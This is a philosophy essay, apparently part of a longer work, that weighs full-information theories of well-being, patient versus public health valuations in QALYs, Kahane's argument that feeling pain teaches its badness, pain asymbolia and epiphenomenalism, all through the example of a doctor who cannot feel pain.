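In his 2006 master's thesis, which Gwern discusses, Stephen Campbell proposes ranking lives by having a judge live through them in pairs, forgetting who she is each time, and then say which felt more satisfying from the inside. A life gets two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. Suppose she can't choose between lives X and Y, or between Y and Z, but is sure that X was more satisfying than Z. Then X scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1, so she has a ranking even though two of her three comparisons were ties. Campbell expects different judges to agree, at least roughly, because they are reporting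 how the same lives felt.

That expectation is reasonable, but only because he has changed the question. His judges don't say which life they want, so the monk and the actor no longer have to agree about the monk's life. Each life has some degree of satisfaction whatever the judges prefer, and their preferences are only evidence of it. Anyone who thinks that a good life is one that feels good can accept this and set Sobel's dilemma aside, but Brandt and Railton can't, because they wanted the preference itself to determine what was good.

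They could give up the demand for a complete ranking. One reader of Gwern's essay suggested that if some equally well-informed advisers recommend life A and others recommend life B, neither life is better, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. This is attractive for the choice between the monastery and the stage. Nearly every adviser would still prefer a day reading a good book to a day being attacked by baboons, to use another reader's example. Sobel's argument doesn't threaten choices this easy, but people can make those without an adviser.

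In his 2006 dissertation, Anton Tupa rejects the idea that the adviser must live the lives. He finds it hard to see how knowing what something is like could be "evaluative in any important sense", and thinks a judge could assess a life perfectly from facts about it. If he is right, the doctor was already a competent judge. His view is easier to believe about seeing red than about pain, since how pain feels is what most people object to. Still, it has some force against Sobel's example of the drinker, who may have known all he needed to know before he saw the car keys but not cared enough.

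### Whether the adviser's wishes are authoritative

Even if a fully informed adviser were possible, someone might ask why her wishes should count. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) begins with choices between a secular life and a religious one, or between the arts and business. Each path would turn the chooser into a different person, who would come to value some of what that path contained. The fact that a believer would be glad to have chosen the religious life therefore gives little support for choosing it, since an unbeliever would also be glad to have chosen the secular one.

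In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) explains that Rosati also thinks what is good for someone must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who has lived thousands of lives may care about things that don't matter to the actual person. If she advises a happy accountant to become a hermit, he can fairly ask what her wishes have to do with him.

Sobel answers this kind of worry with the example of a man who would love butter pecan ice cream if he tried it. The flavour suits him now, even though he has never wanted it. Visitors to a town ask residents which restaurants are good, and don't feel that the advice threatens their identity. This works because dinner barely changes a visitor's tastes. Ten years in a hermitage would change the accountant's, so it is less clear that the advice reveals a taste he already had.

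Rosati starts from the claim that nothing can be intrinsically good for a person unless she is capable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) examines her five arguments for this claim and finds that none succeeds. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, accepts more of Rosati's case. Rosati had objected that the theory ties a person to the desires she has now, although she may hold ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her, so an adviser would take them into account. An accountant would give his adviser a reason to mention the hermitage if he wished he were less attached to comfort, but not if he were happy with his comforts.

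The doctor's choice falls between the ice cream and hermitage cases. She wants to keep her joints and go on practising medicine, and would presumably still want both after the cure, so an adviser could tell her a good deal about how well life with pain would serve those aims. But pain might also make her more cautious and lead her to value caution. In that case, the adviser's approval of the change would be weaker evidence, because a doctor who refused the cure might be just as glad to have stayed bold.

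### Giving an illness a number

Many health services compare treatments, such as a hip replacement and a cancer drug, by estimating how much each improves people's health and for how long. They give each state of health a value on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. States that people consider worse than death get negative values. They then multiply the value by the number of years spent in the state to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs.

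The time trade-off is one way to find the value of living with an illness. An interviewer describes an illness that causes daily pain and makes stairs difficult, then asks someone to choose between ten years with it and a shorter time in full health, each followed by death. The interviewer varies the shorter time until the person finds the two options equally good. If that happens at seven years, the value is 7/10, or 0.7.

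Suppose members of the public, who imagine the illness, rate life with it at 0.7 on average, and patients who have it rate it at 0.9. A treatment that costs £30,000 would cure it for ten years. The treatment gains 10 × (1 − 0.7) = 3 QALYs by the public's figure, at £10,000 each, and 1 QALY by the patients' figure, at £30,000. A health service that paid up to £20,000 for a QALY would buy the treatment if it used the public's figure but not if it used the patients'.

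Giving more weight to the patients' preferences would therefore make a cure for their illness look like worse value. But a drug that kept them alive for ten more years without curing them would look like better value, because it would gain 9 QALYs instead of 7.

Most official values come from the public. Patients usually fill in a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Researchers then look up the value that a sample of the public, most of whom have never been in the state described, gave to that combination of answers. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England, asked in its 2022 manual for values based on the preferences of a representative sample of the UK public. Sweden is the best-known exception. Its Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency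 says in its guidelines that it prefers values given by people who are in the state concerned, and Swedish researchers have estimated such values from people's ratings of their own health.

### Why patients and the public disagree

Havi Carel, Ian James Kidd and Richard Pettigrew wrote in 2016 that people with conditions such as paraplegia, kidney failure and cancer consistently rate their well-being higher than healthy people do when asked to imagine having those conditions. According to Villiger, Carel and her colleagues suggest that serious illness is transformative in Paul's sense, so healthy people can't know what it is like until they have it.

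Ignorance of the feeling is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain why healthy people err in one direction. People who don't know what kidney failure is like could just as easily imagine it as better than it is. Some evidence also comes from people who do know the feeling. In 2006 Dylan Smith and colleagues found that people who had had a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag) reversed gave life with one a lower value than current patients did. Both groups had lived with a colostomy, but the former patients had lived without one more recently, so Mill might have thought them the better judges. They may equally have forgotten how well they had coped.

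Healthy people may also fail to foresee how far they would adapt. In a 2005 study by Jason Riis and colleagues, 49 people on kidney dialysis and 49 healthy people carried handheld computers for a week and recorded their moods when prompted. The patients' moods were about as good as those of the healthy people, who had expected dialysis to make people much less happy. Because the patients reported how they felt at the time, faulty memories can't explain the result. The result could still be misleading if the patients with the worst moods were less likely to take part.

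Another possibility is that a question about an illness draws attention to what the illness takes away. Someone asked to imagine paraplegia thinks about stairs and not about breakfast, gossip or the football results, which would be much the same. Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson tried to separate this from neglect of adaptation, the failure to consider that people adjust to a disability. Healthy people raised their estimates when asked to remember how they had adapted to bad events in the past, but asking them to think about the parts of life that a disability would not affect did little. Neglect of adaptation is therefore the more likely explanation, at least for the disabilities in those experiments, though a short exercise may not shift anyone's attention for long.

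People can adapt to illness in good or bad ways. A woman who can no longer play the violin may discover that she loves conducting. Another may stop minding because, like the woman who only hopes to avoid a quarrel, she no longer expects to do anything interesting. Both might rate their lives at 0.9 and really be in a good mood when the computer prompts them. Their illnesses are equally bad if only feelings matter. But if what people can do also matters, the second woman's rating leaves out a loss that she has stopped noticing, and a healthy violinist might see that loss more clearly than she does.

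Finally, patients and the public may mean different things by the same answer. A patient who rates her health at 8 out of 10 may be comparing herself with other people on the ward, while a healthy person who gives the same state a 5 may be comparing it with a weekend in the hills. They might agree about how it feels. Moods recorded through the day may have the same problem, since they are also rated on a personal scale. The time trade-off avoids it because a year is the same length for everyone, but a patient's answer, like Ann's choices about risk, may reflect concern for her family rather than how ill she feels.

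### Whose values to use

The usual argument for using the public's values is that the public pays. People who contribute to a health service without knowing which illnesses they will get are choosing a kind of insurance, and they have a claim to choose it by their own preferences. This argument has some force, but people who buy insurance also want to know what they are insuring against. If they would pay less to avoid dialysis once they learned how people on dialysis feel, using the answers they gave before learning this doesn't respect their preferences very well.

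One compromise is to ask the public after telling them how patients rate the illness, how the ratings change over time, and what patients have stopped doing. This puts the public in the position of the adviser who learns from reports. Sobel objected that she could know all this and still miss its importance, and some members of the public surely would. But a valuation only needs a reasonable estimate of how bad one illness is, not a person who can take in every possible life. When reports move the public's figure towards the patients', they correct at least part of the error without anyone having to experience the illness. The doctor could use her complete files in the same way, and would be less likely than most people to forget that patients adapt.

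Patients' ratings deserve more weight on how an illness feels from day to day, because the public has to guess. That priority doesn't extend to whether a lost ability matters when the person no longer misses it. Having been ill doesn't settle that question, because current patients, former patients and healthy people each have only a partial view of it.

Dementia makes the problem harder. A healthy woman may sign an instruction telling doctors not to treat her infections if she develops severe dementia. Years later, she seems to enjoy her days and shows no wish to die. Villiger reports an argument by Walsh (2020) that such instructions may carry little moral weight, because people who sign them don't know what the disease will be like or how it will change their preferences. Only the woman herself has had both experiences, but she can't compare them because she no longer remembers what she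 was afraid of losing, so nobody can be the judge Mill's test requires. Her doctors can find out a good deal about how her days feel, but they still have to decide how much her earlier wishes count.

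## Whether feeling pain teaches that pain is bad

Patients and the public may disagree about how bad an illness is, but both assume that pain is bad. So does the doctor, although she has only other people's word for it. Suppose she takes the cure for her insensitivity, puts her hand on a hot pan and feels pain for the first time. Guy Kahane thinks she learns how a burn feels, and also that pain is bad and that she has a reason to avoid it. Some well-known theories of what reasons are can't explain how this could be new to her.

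### The normative knowledge argument

Kahane (2009), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, draws inspiration from Jackson's Mary to challenge internalism about practical reason, the view that a person's reasons for acting depend on what motivates her. (Mørch gives the target as externalism, but Kahane himself names internalism.) Robertson starts from Bernard Williams's most basic version, in which someone has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve one of her motives, which include desires, aims, interests and commitments. A pianist who wants to keep playing therefore has a reason not to burn her hand, and so does anyone who hates being burned. Someone who cared about nothing that a burn could affect would have no such reason.

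The argument goes roughly as follows, in a reconstruction that doesn't use Kahane's own wording.

1. Before she feels pain, the doctor knows everything about it that a person can learn without feeling it, including what she and everyone else want and would come to want.
2. When she first feels pain, she learns something normative, namely that pain is bad and that she has a reason to avoid it.
3. If internalism is true, her reasons to avoid pain depend entirely on her motives and on what would serve them.
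4. She already knew all about her motives and what would serve them.
5. So if internalism is true, she had nothing normative left to learn about pain.
6. But she did learn something normative, so internalism is false.

Kahane thinks that other theories face a similar difficulty if they trace value to people's attitudes or to some procedure for working out what to value. Railton's theory may be one of them. The doctor had already learned from her files what her fully informed self would want for her, so it is unclear what the pain from the pan could teach her about her own good.

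The doctor has always known what burns do to skin and how long they keep people off work. According to Kahane, burning herself on the pan teaches her something narrower, that the pain would be bad even if her skin healed at once. Mitchell makes a similar distinction in *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?*, where he imagines a torturer drilling into his tooth. The drilling damages the tooth and frightens him, and both are bad for him, but arguably the unpleasant pain is also bad in itself.

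The step from 4 to 5 needs further support. Someone can know that a glass contains H2O without knowing that it contains water, if she doesn't know that water is H2O. Similarly, the doctor might have known all about her motives without realising that they gave her reasons. But if that was all she was missing, she needed a philosophical argument, and it would be odd if the pain from a hot pan could teach her the same thing.

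### Being told that pain is bad

The main difficulty is the claim that the doctor learned something normative. People have told her that pain is bad for as long as she can remember. They were in a position to know and had no reason to lie, and she believed them. People can gain knowledge this way, as when they learn from others that arsenic is poisonous. It would also be strange to say that she had spent a career relieving pain without knowing there was any point in it. If she already knew that pain was bad, she can't have learned it from the pan.

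Kahane's best answer, and his view as Mørch reports it, is that the doctor learned *why* pain is bad. Similarly, a student might learn from a reliable teacher that there is no largest prime number and follow the proof a year later. Her belief was already correct, but now she understands why it is true. The doctor, with her hand under the cold tap, may think that pain is bad because it feels like this.

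That answer saves the argument, but it makes the disputed claim stronger. An internalist can agree that the doctor already knew people had reasons to avoid pain, but not that she has just discovered what those reasons rest on, because he thinks they rest on motives, which her files covered. If she has really found out that the feeling gives people a reason to avoid it whether or not they mind it, then internalism is false. He will reply that she has only discovered what it was that people minded.

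In *Metaethical Experientialism*, Lee defends a related claim, that anyone who knows what extreme pain is like is in a position to know that it is bad. He cites Kahane for the converse, that someone with a purely functional concept of pain, like the doctor's before the cure, could think and talk about pain but arguably couldn't work out from that concept that pain is bad. This is plausible, but it doesn't rule out her learning it from others, as most people learn that arsenic is poisonous.

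### Whether the reason is new

An internalist might say instead that the doctor didn't know about her reason because she didn't yet have it. While her hand is on the pan, she badly wants a certain feeling to stop, and she has never wanted that before. This new desire gives her a new reason. Similarly, a man who falls in love with someone from Leeds gains reasons to visit Leeds, but we wouldn't say he had been ignorant of them the week before.

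This explains why she snatches her hand away. Afterwards, she might think that she had a reason not to touch the pan even before she touched it. The theory explains this less well, because a desire that began when she touched the pan can't account for an earlier reason. The internalist could add that she had always wanted to avoid any experience she would hate while having it. Most people do want that, so his theory gives the right answer for them.

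Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pain like anyone else, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, though he knows he will scream when Tuesday comes. Simple internalism implies that he has no reason today to choose the ache, unless it would serve some other motive of his. Most people find this hard to believe. Sharon Street has defended the possibility that someone like him is perfectly coherent, and an internalist may decide to accept the implication.

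Lee's view doesn't settle the matter, and he says it is compatible with what Street claims about such people. He argues that pain is bad, but takes no position on whether something's being bad gives anyone a reason to prevent it. Kahane needs to show both that pain is bad and that this gives people a reason to prevent it, because internalism is a theory of reasons. An internalist could therefore accept everything Lee says about the burn and still deny that the man who doesn't care what happens to him on Tuesdays has a reason to book Wednesday.

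### From the feeling to its badness

The doctor may also have learned nothing normative from the pan. Perhaps she learned only a descriptive fact, how a burn feels, and combined it with her existing belief that a feeling people hate so much must be bad. This possibility is easy to miss because "it feels bad" can describe a feeling, whereas "it is bad" means that it makes someone's life, or the world, worse.

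Lee separates these two meanings and argues that how pain feels still explains why it is bad. He imagines someone who discovers that a demon has faked every experience she has ever had. She would stop believing in the tomatoes she had seen, since a thing can look red when nothing red is there, but she wouldn't be tempted to conclude that nothing bad had happened when she was in pain. Lee also considers the objection that "this is bad" doesn't follow from "this hurts" without the extra premise that whatever hurts is bad. He replies that "this is G" never follows by logic alone from "this is F" when F and G are different predicates, so the missing premise isn't special evidence of a gap between facts and values.

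Lee's best example is a person he calls a hedonic invert. Her burns hurt exactly as much as other people's, but she concludes from how they feel that burns are good. Philosophers have argued that a perfectly rational person could think it is fine to kill for fun, but Lee knows of nobody who has argued that a hedonic invert could be perfectly rational. If the way a burn feels were neutral information, like how long it lasted, her conclusion should seem no more irrational than other repellent opinions. It seems more irrational, as though she had failed to take in what she was feeling.

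This is a strong reason to think that nobody could sensibly judge pain to be *good* because of how it feels. It is a weaker argument against someone who thinks nothing is good or bad. Lee grants that such a person isn't talking nonsense and can have felt plenty of pain. He thinks they are denying something easy to know, as some metaphysicians do when they deny that there are tables. That may be right, but it won't persuade anyone who isn't already convinced, and Lee says his aim is to remove obstacles to the obvious view, not to persuade sceptics.

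*Against meta-ethical hedonism* disputes the idea that people have special access to the badness of pain. One of its arguments is directed at the view that badness is something over and above anything in the natural world. Feelings are part of the natural world, so on this view the doctor's awareness of her burn, however direct, is not awareness of its badness. Lee avoids the problem by counting the badness of experiences as a natural fact that follows from how they feel.

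If the pain is evidence of its own badness, the doctor needn't be directly aware of the badness itself. In *Acquaintance, knowledge, and value*, Atiq (2021) treats acquaintance with a sensation as a kind of knowledge, and argues that what people know in this way can support their beliefs about what is good or right. He compares this to learning from Sarah that Sam committed a hit-and-run, which gives someone a reason to believe that Sam committed a felony. Unlike a statement, a pain can't be true or false, but Atiq thinks that people can reason from it too.

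Treating the doctor's pain as evidence that pain is bad seems the best reply to the charge that she learned only a neutral fact. Evidence needn't be the same kind of thing as what it supports, just as smoke isn't fire. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, hold that only propositions can be evidence, so her evidence would be that the burn feels like this, not the burn itself. That would hardly matter here, because she couldn't have fully grasped that proposition before the cure either. The comparison with smoke has a more important limit. People learned to treat smoke as evidence of fire by seeing the two together, but nobody has ever checked pains against a separate measure of how bad they were. The feeling must therefore support the conclusion directly, and someone who doubts that it shows anything about value will doubt this too.

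Atiq also argues that some of the knowledge is lost when the sensation ends. Suppose Mary returns to her black-and-white room with a perfect ability to picture red, and doesn't use it for years. When she finally pictures red again, she may well feel she is rediscovering it. Since her ability never weakened, Atiq infers that she was already missing something a few seconds after she stopped looking. If the same is true of pain, the doctor will have lost part of what she learned from the pan by the time she is back on the ward, and her colleague, who isn't in pain either, will lack it too. It would be surprising if good decisions about pain depended on that part, because people would then have to be in pain to make them.

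### New abilities and new concepts

Following the replies to Jackson, one could accept that the pan changes the doctor but deny that she learns a new normative fact. She might gain only an ability or a new way of thinking. Mørch thinks that an argument from normative knowledge is open to this reply. On some views, calling pain bad expresses opposition to it rather than describing it. Before the cure, the doctor could oppose pain only out of decency, as someone who has never been homesick might oppose homesickness. Afterwards she can oppose it wholeheartedly, and she might mistake this change for the discovery of a fact.

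In a passage Mørch quotes, David Chalmers remarks that people can deny that there are moral facts because such facts aren't forced on them as feelings are. Kahane answers that the badness of pain is forced on people, through a feeling. It does seem that way to someone holding a hot pan. But someone who had suddenly come to oppose something completely would probably also feel as if its badness had been forced on her. So the strength of the impression doesn't settle whether feeling pain teaches people that it is bad.

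Saying that she has a new concept of an old fact helps the internalist less than it helps the physicalist. Suppose the old fact is that she is in a certain brain state, which is the feeling of pain and is bad because of how it feels. Physicalism can still be true, since she has learned nothing beyond the physical facts. But internalism requires the badness to come from her motives, and here it doesn't. Internalism can still be true only if the old fact is about a motive, such as her wish to be rid of the sensation, and the internalist has to argue for that separately.

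### Pain that doesn't bother people

So far both sides have assumed that what the doctor feels at the stove is unpleasant. In 1928, Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman with brain damage who hardly reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her. When they pricked her palm, she smiled, winced a little and said it hurt. Then she laughed, held her hand out further and turned it so they could reach every side. They called the condition pain asymbolia. Later patients with the condition could tell a sharp touch from a dull one but still made little or no effort to pull away. They also ignored threats, including those that involved no touch.

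The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics' *Pain for Ethicists* notes that the scientific literature describes many patients who, for various reasons, say they feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. Daniel Dennett pointed out that such reports clash with basic intuitions about pain. *Conceptualizing suffering and pain* calls asymbolia the only convincing argument against treating unpleasantness as part of what pain is.

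If these patients have the same feeling as everyone else and it isn't bad for them, the feeling can't be what makes pain bad, and the doctor can't have learned that it is. Whether they do have the same feeling is disputed. Grahek thought they don't, because they have lost the unpleasant part of ordinary pain. Colin Klein, in *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* (2015), argues that the pain is normal but the patient no longer cares what happens to her body, so neither pain nor threats move her. David Bain, in *Pains That Don't Hurt* (2014), agrees with Klein that the patients don't care about their bodies, but thinks this alters the pain itself, which no longer presents what is happening to the body as bad and so, as Grahek thought, isn't unpleasant.

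Klein can explain why these patients ignore a raised fist, which is awkward for Grahek because losing a part of pain wouldn't obviously have that effect. But it doesn't follow that their pain is intact, because a single loss of concern could both change the pain and make them ignore threats. Bain's account therefore explains the indifference to threats without implying that a woman who laughs when a needle goes into her palm feels exactly what other people feel. The evidence is thin, though, because there are few such patients, their brain damage may affect how they describe themselves, and "it hurts, but it doesn't bother me" fits all three accounts.

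Kahane's argument is safe if Grahek or Bain is right. Suppose the doctor's cure goes wrong and leaves her asymbolic. She touches the pan, feels something hot and sharp, and finds it funny. She would have learned a good deal about what burns are like, but not why anyone minds them. Only the unpleasantness, which she still hasn't felt, could then teach her that pain is bad. Lee takes this view by using "pain" only for experiences that hurt. That is a fair way to use the word, but it doesn't show that asymbolics lack a feeling rather than a dislike.

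If Klein is right, Kahane has more to explain, because an asymbolic would have everything the doctor had at the stove except concern for her own body, yet would see nothing to worry about. Kahane could say that her pain is still bad for her but she has lost the ability to respond to it, much as someone with severe depression may be unmoved by the prospect of starving. That is possible, but it is harder to believe when the patient laughs than when she seems distressed.

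### Whether pain is bad because people dislike it

Lee describes three ways the hurtfulness of pain could be related to people's dislike of it. First, people may dislike pain because it hurts. Then, even if the dislike is what makes pain bad, it comes from the feeling, and someone who knows the feeling can see why pain is bad. Second, pain may hurt because people dislike it. The feeling can still explain why pain is bad, although the dislike now explains the feeling. Third, the hurting and the dislike may be independent. Only in this case does the dislike compete with the feeling as an explanation of why pain is bad. Two people could then have exactly the same total experience while only one of them disliked it. Lee finds this almost impossible to imagine for torture, and if it did happen, he would still find it hard to believe that the experience wasn't bad for the person who didn't dislike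 it.

The second possibility is the most useful to an internalist. If a burn hurts only because the doctor dislikes it, she can learn that it is bad by feeling it, but the feeling depends on her attitude. Lee admits that it is hard to say whether such a view counts as making value objective. So internalism could be true even if, as he claims, the feeling explains the badness.

In *Subjectivists Should Say*, Hawkins describes how philosophers disagree about why pain is bad. Subjectivists about pain hold that it is bad for someone only because she dislikes it, at the time and for its own sake. L. W. Sumner thinks that pain is a distinctive kind of experience that people usually dislike. Chris Heathwood and Sobel deny that all pains share a feeling. A headache, a stubbed toe and a burn seem quite unlike one another, and Heathwood says that each is a pain, and is bad, because the person dislikes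 it. Objectivists, including Kahane, hold that pain is bad because of its unpleasant quality, and that people dislike it in response to that quality.

Each view has an awkward consequence. The subjectivist can't say that pain is bad because of how it feels, which nearly everyone wants to say. The objectivist has to say that an unpleasant sensation is bad for someone even when she enjoys or values it, as people do with very hot food or a hard massage. Hawkins proposes a mixed view, close to one Gwen Bradford has defended, on which an unpleasant sensation is bad for someone unless she has a positive attitude to it, in which case it is good for her. A runner who relishes the burning in her legs isn't worse off for it, but if she were indifferent to it, it would still be bad for her because of how it felt. Lee mentions another mixed view, that the feeling and the dislike each make pain worse.

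Patients with asymbolia show that people can feel pain without disliking it, and that when they don't dislike it, it doesn't seem bad. Many people conclude that the badness of pain must come from the dislike, which would settle the question in favour of subjectivism. Kahane (2009), in *Pain, dislike and experience*, replies that both observations are compatible with pain being objectively bad because of how it feels.

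Disliking a sensation may change how the whole experience feels, so a pain could be bad because of how it feels even if it is bad only when disliked. A man might not mind an ache until he hears that it will last all night. If his new dislike makes the ache unpleasant, and the unpleasantness is what is bad, then the ache wasn't bad before, but its badness now consists in how it feels. A subjectivist may answer that the dislike fully explains why the ache is bad. But the dislike only causes the unpleasantness, just as a dripping tap may cause the lack of sleep that makes a night bad.

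Kahane goes further and claims that the most plausible account of pain is incompatible with subjectivism. Asymbolia doesn't establish that either. It shows that something is missing when pain isn't bad, but the two sides disagree about whether it is the unpleasant feeling or the dislike. Settling this would require a case in which the unpleasant feeling was clearly present and the dislike clearly absent. Nobody has found one, as Lee would expect if neither can occur without the other.

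### What the doctor would do differently

If Kahane is right, the doctor returns to work understanding better why the man with the kidney stone should have relief. She would still give the dose to whichever patient was in worse pain, because she already did that on other people's authority. She would also give the burned woman's husband the same explanation, though she would now understand it better.

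Her choices could change where feelings and motives favour different options. Suppose Parfit's man needs a procedure and lets her pick the day, though he says he prefers Tuesday. The procedure would cause 8 units of pain on Tuesday and 2 on Wednesday, when an anaesthetist is free. Ignoring his preference would do as much harm as 3 units of pain. If the pain counts against Tuesday even though he doesn't care about it now, Wednesday is better by 6 − 3 = 3 units. If it doesn't count, Tuesday is better by 3. She should book Wednesday if she thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that the pain counts.

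If the doctor is already 90 per cent sure, and nothing she could feel by touching the pan would take her below 60 per cent, touching it has no value for this decision. If she is 40 per cent sure, and touching the pan would settle the question for certain, she has a 0.4 chance of switching to an option that is better by 3 units, so touching it is worth 1.2 units. But a burn might not settle the question. She might learn that pain is bad while it lasts and still wonder whether a man who doesn't care about next Tuesday has a reason to care. An argument might help her answer that more than another burn would.

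She might also learn roughly how bad pain is. Lee thinks that anyone who knows what an experience is like can know approximately how good or bad it is. The doctor had already learned from her files how pains compare with one another and what people would give up to avoid them. After the burn, she could compare a minute of pain directly with other things she has cared about in her own life, and she might decide that the hospital should spend more on preventing such minutes and less on hearing aids. The word "approximately" matters, since most of the students in the cold-water experiment had felt both trials and still chose the one with more discomfort. One burn is also a small sample, so she would be sensible to check her new estimate against the files before moving any money.

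## Whether a feeling must have effects for knowledge of it to change a choice

Suppose that a week after burning her hand on the pan, the doctor signs a form moving £20,000 from hearing aids to pain relief. She tells the finance officer that she now knows how bad pain is. Her explanation seems to imply that the hurtfulness of the burn affected her. But in 1982 Jackson held that hurtfulness has no effect on anything physical, which would include the movement of her pen.

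On that view, her nerves and brain account for everything that happened between the pan and the signature. Suppose there were a second doctor, identical to her atom for atom, who had never felt anything. Philosophers call such a duplicate a zombie. The zombie's skin would blister and her brain would change in the same way. A week later she would sign the same form and give the finance officer the same explanation, though in her case it would be false. By her own calculation, touching the pan would be worth as much to her as it was to the doctor, because it had the same chance of changing what she would do. If the two choose alike and only one knows how pain feels, it is hard to see what that knowledge contributed.

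### Jackson's defence of feelings without effects

Jackson argued that one thing can seem obviously to cause another when it doesn't. When Lee Marvin's fist crosses the screen in a Western and John Wayne's head jerks back, the image of the fist doesn't move the image of the head. The film and the projector produce both. Similarly, it seems obvious that people let go of hot pans partly because it hurts, but one event in the brain could produce both the pain and the letting go.

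Jackson argued that feelings could have evolved even if they do nothing, because some traits are by-products of useful ones. A polar bear's heavy coat slows it down, but a coat thick enough to keep it warm was bound to be heavy. Feelings might likewise be by-products of brain processes that help animals survive. He admitted that this leaves it a mystery how brains produce feelings, but said that people should expect such mysteries, since understanding this one didn't help their ancestors survive. He compared people to imaginary intelligent sea slugs whose sciences work well on the ocean floor, and whose tougher-minded philosophers are wrongly sure that those sciences can describe everything.

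Jackson left open whether the hurtfulness of pain affects other mental states, and thought that people could hardly be aware of it otherwise. So the burn's hurtfulness might help to produce the doctor's knowledge of how it felt. But on his view hurtfulness has no physical effects, so whatever it adds to her knowledge can't change her brain, and the zombie still signs the form.

### How she could know about it

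People usually know about events through their effects. The doctor knows that the pan is on the stove because light from it has reached her eyes. *Not so epiphenomenal qualia* (1996) uses this point to object to Jackson. If knowing about something requires a causal connection with it, nobody can know about feelings that cause nothing, so Mary's discovery can't have been about one. The objection is weakest in assuming that all knowledge requires such a connection, since people know that there is no largest prime number, and numbers don't cause anything. But a burn is an event at a particular time, and it would be odd if someone could know about it when nothing connected her knowledge to it.

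In 2018 David Chalmers raised a related difficulty about what people say. The doctor may say that no description of a brain could have told her what the burn was like. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, a complete explanation of why she says this won't include the feeling. The zombie says the same thing and is wrong, so the doctor seems merely lucky to be right. In a remark quoted in *Psychophysical Harmony*, Chalmers said that consciousness can then look like "something of a fortunate and optional extra". Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, questions how Chalmers states the problem and offers another version, about the reasons that feelings give people.

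Jackson's film example suggests a reply, that one brain state produces both the feeling and the announcement. *Psychophysical Harmony* answers by comparing two machines. The first always crunches before it prints "HIGH" and buzzes softly before it prints "LOUD". A shared mechanism could explain this completely. The second plays a high note before it prints "HIGH" and a loud one before it prints "LOUD". A shared mechanism would explain why each noise goes with its word, but not why the word correctly describes the noise. The doctor is like the second machine, because what she says about the burn correctly describes it.

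Jackson eventually gave up his argument against physicalism. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he starts from the fact that people know what pain is like even when they aren't in pain, because past pains have left traces in memory. A false memory trace would give them the same knowledge, so he now thinks it was always a mistake to say that someone must have felt pain to know what it is like. A sufficiently skilled surgeon could have given the doctor such a trace without the burn. The trace has purely physical causes. Jackson adds a rough rule that people shouldn't hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of how they came by them requires. The best theory of how the doctor came by her new opinions involves heat, nerves and brain cells, so she shouldn't conclude that she has found out about something non-physical.

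He also stopped relying on his example of the two newspapers, which he had used to argue that screams can be evidence of feelings that don't cause them. A reader knows that the papers cover the same matches only because newspapers have affected him. Feelings that cause nothing have never affected anyone's beliefs, so it is unclear how anyone could have learned that such feelings share a cause with screams.

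Jackson still had to explain why Mary seems to learn something non-physical. He suggests that experience is an unusually quick way of getting complicated information. Someone who lands in Chicago and wants to know whether the weather is typical for the season has to collect many facts. In his later view, sensations give people similarly complicated information, about how events inside them relate to other things, without that effort. Because the information comes so easily, people mistake it for information about a simple inner quality, and since no physical quality fits, they suppose that the quality is non-physical. If he is right, the doctor learned from her burn with less work, but she learned nothing that her files left out.

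Dualists, who hold that feelings are not physical, can reply that knowledge of one's own pain doesn't depend on the pain's effects. *Acquaintance, Parsimony, and Epiphenomenalism* says that most dualists, and some physicalists, think Mary gains her knowledge by acquaintance and couldn't have inferred it from physical facts. If the doctor is directly aware of her pain, the pain doesn't need to cause her knowledge of it. This is plausible while her hand is on the pan, but she signs the form a week later, when she has only a memory, and memories depend on causes. Acquaintance might explain how she knew what the burn was like without explaining how that knowledge affected her decision.

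### Four accounts of the signature

If the doctor's feelings are epiphenomenal, meaning that they have no effects, the burn changed her decision by changing her brain. She was right to tell the finance officer that she knew how bad pain was, but if she meant that the way it felt had made her sign, she was mistaken. Her decision could still be a good one, because if laws of nature reliably connect brain states with feelings, a brain that responds to damage in the right way will tend to make choices that suit the feelings.

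Physicalists can say that the hurtfulness made her sign, because on their view it is a state of her brain and brain states have effects. They also deny that a zombie copy of the doctor is possible, because a perfect physical copy of her would feel what she feels, just as a perfect copy of a glass of H2O would be a glass of water. On this view, though, the doctor may not have learned a new fact. If the burn gave her only a new ability or a new concept, it changed her decision in something like the way a map can change a route that a driver had already memorised as a list of street names. That leaves open whether her decision improved.

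Russellian monists think that physics describes what matter does, such as how an electron affects other particles, but not what matter is in itself. On their view, feelings, or simpler ingredients from which feelings arise, underlie the behaviour that physics describes. The doctor's pain could then help to move her pen without breaking any physical law. She could still learn a new fact by feeling it, because her files record only what things cause and what causes them. But Russellian monists have to say that something like feeling, or at least its raw material, is present throughout nature, and that enough of it in the right arrangement makes up the pain of a burn.

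Illusionists hold that phenomenal character only seems to exist, and Shabasson holds this about the kind of experience that puzzles philosophers. If they are right, the doctor and her zombie twin are in the same position. Both have states that make them scream, remember, sign forms and say that science leaves out something about pain. Her files already contained every fact about pain before the cure, so the pan could have given her something, such as the ability to recognise a burn at once, but no new fact.

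If pain is bad because of its phenomenal character and, as illusionists hold, nothing has phenomenal character, then nobody's pain has ever been bad. Most people would sooner give up illusionism than accept this. An illusionist would do better to say that pain is bad for some other reason, perhaps because people desperately want it to stop. Kammerer (2024) argues in *Sentientism still under threat* that phenomenal consciousness probably has no significant role in ethics, which would make this easier to accept. Leonard Dung, by contrast, defends the view that value and moral status depend on sentience. If Kammerer is right, the doctor needn't worry that her files lack the reason for relieving pain, but she can no longer argue that Chalmers's Vulcan has less at stake than a patient on the grounds that it feels nothing good or bad.

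### Mørch's argument

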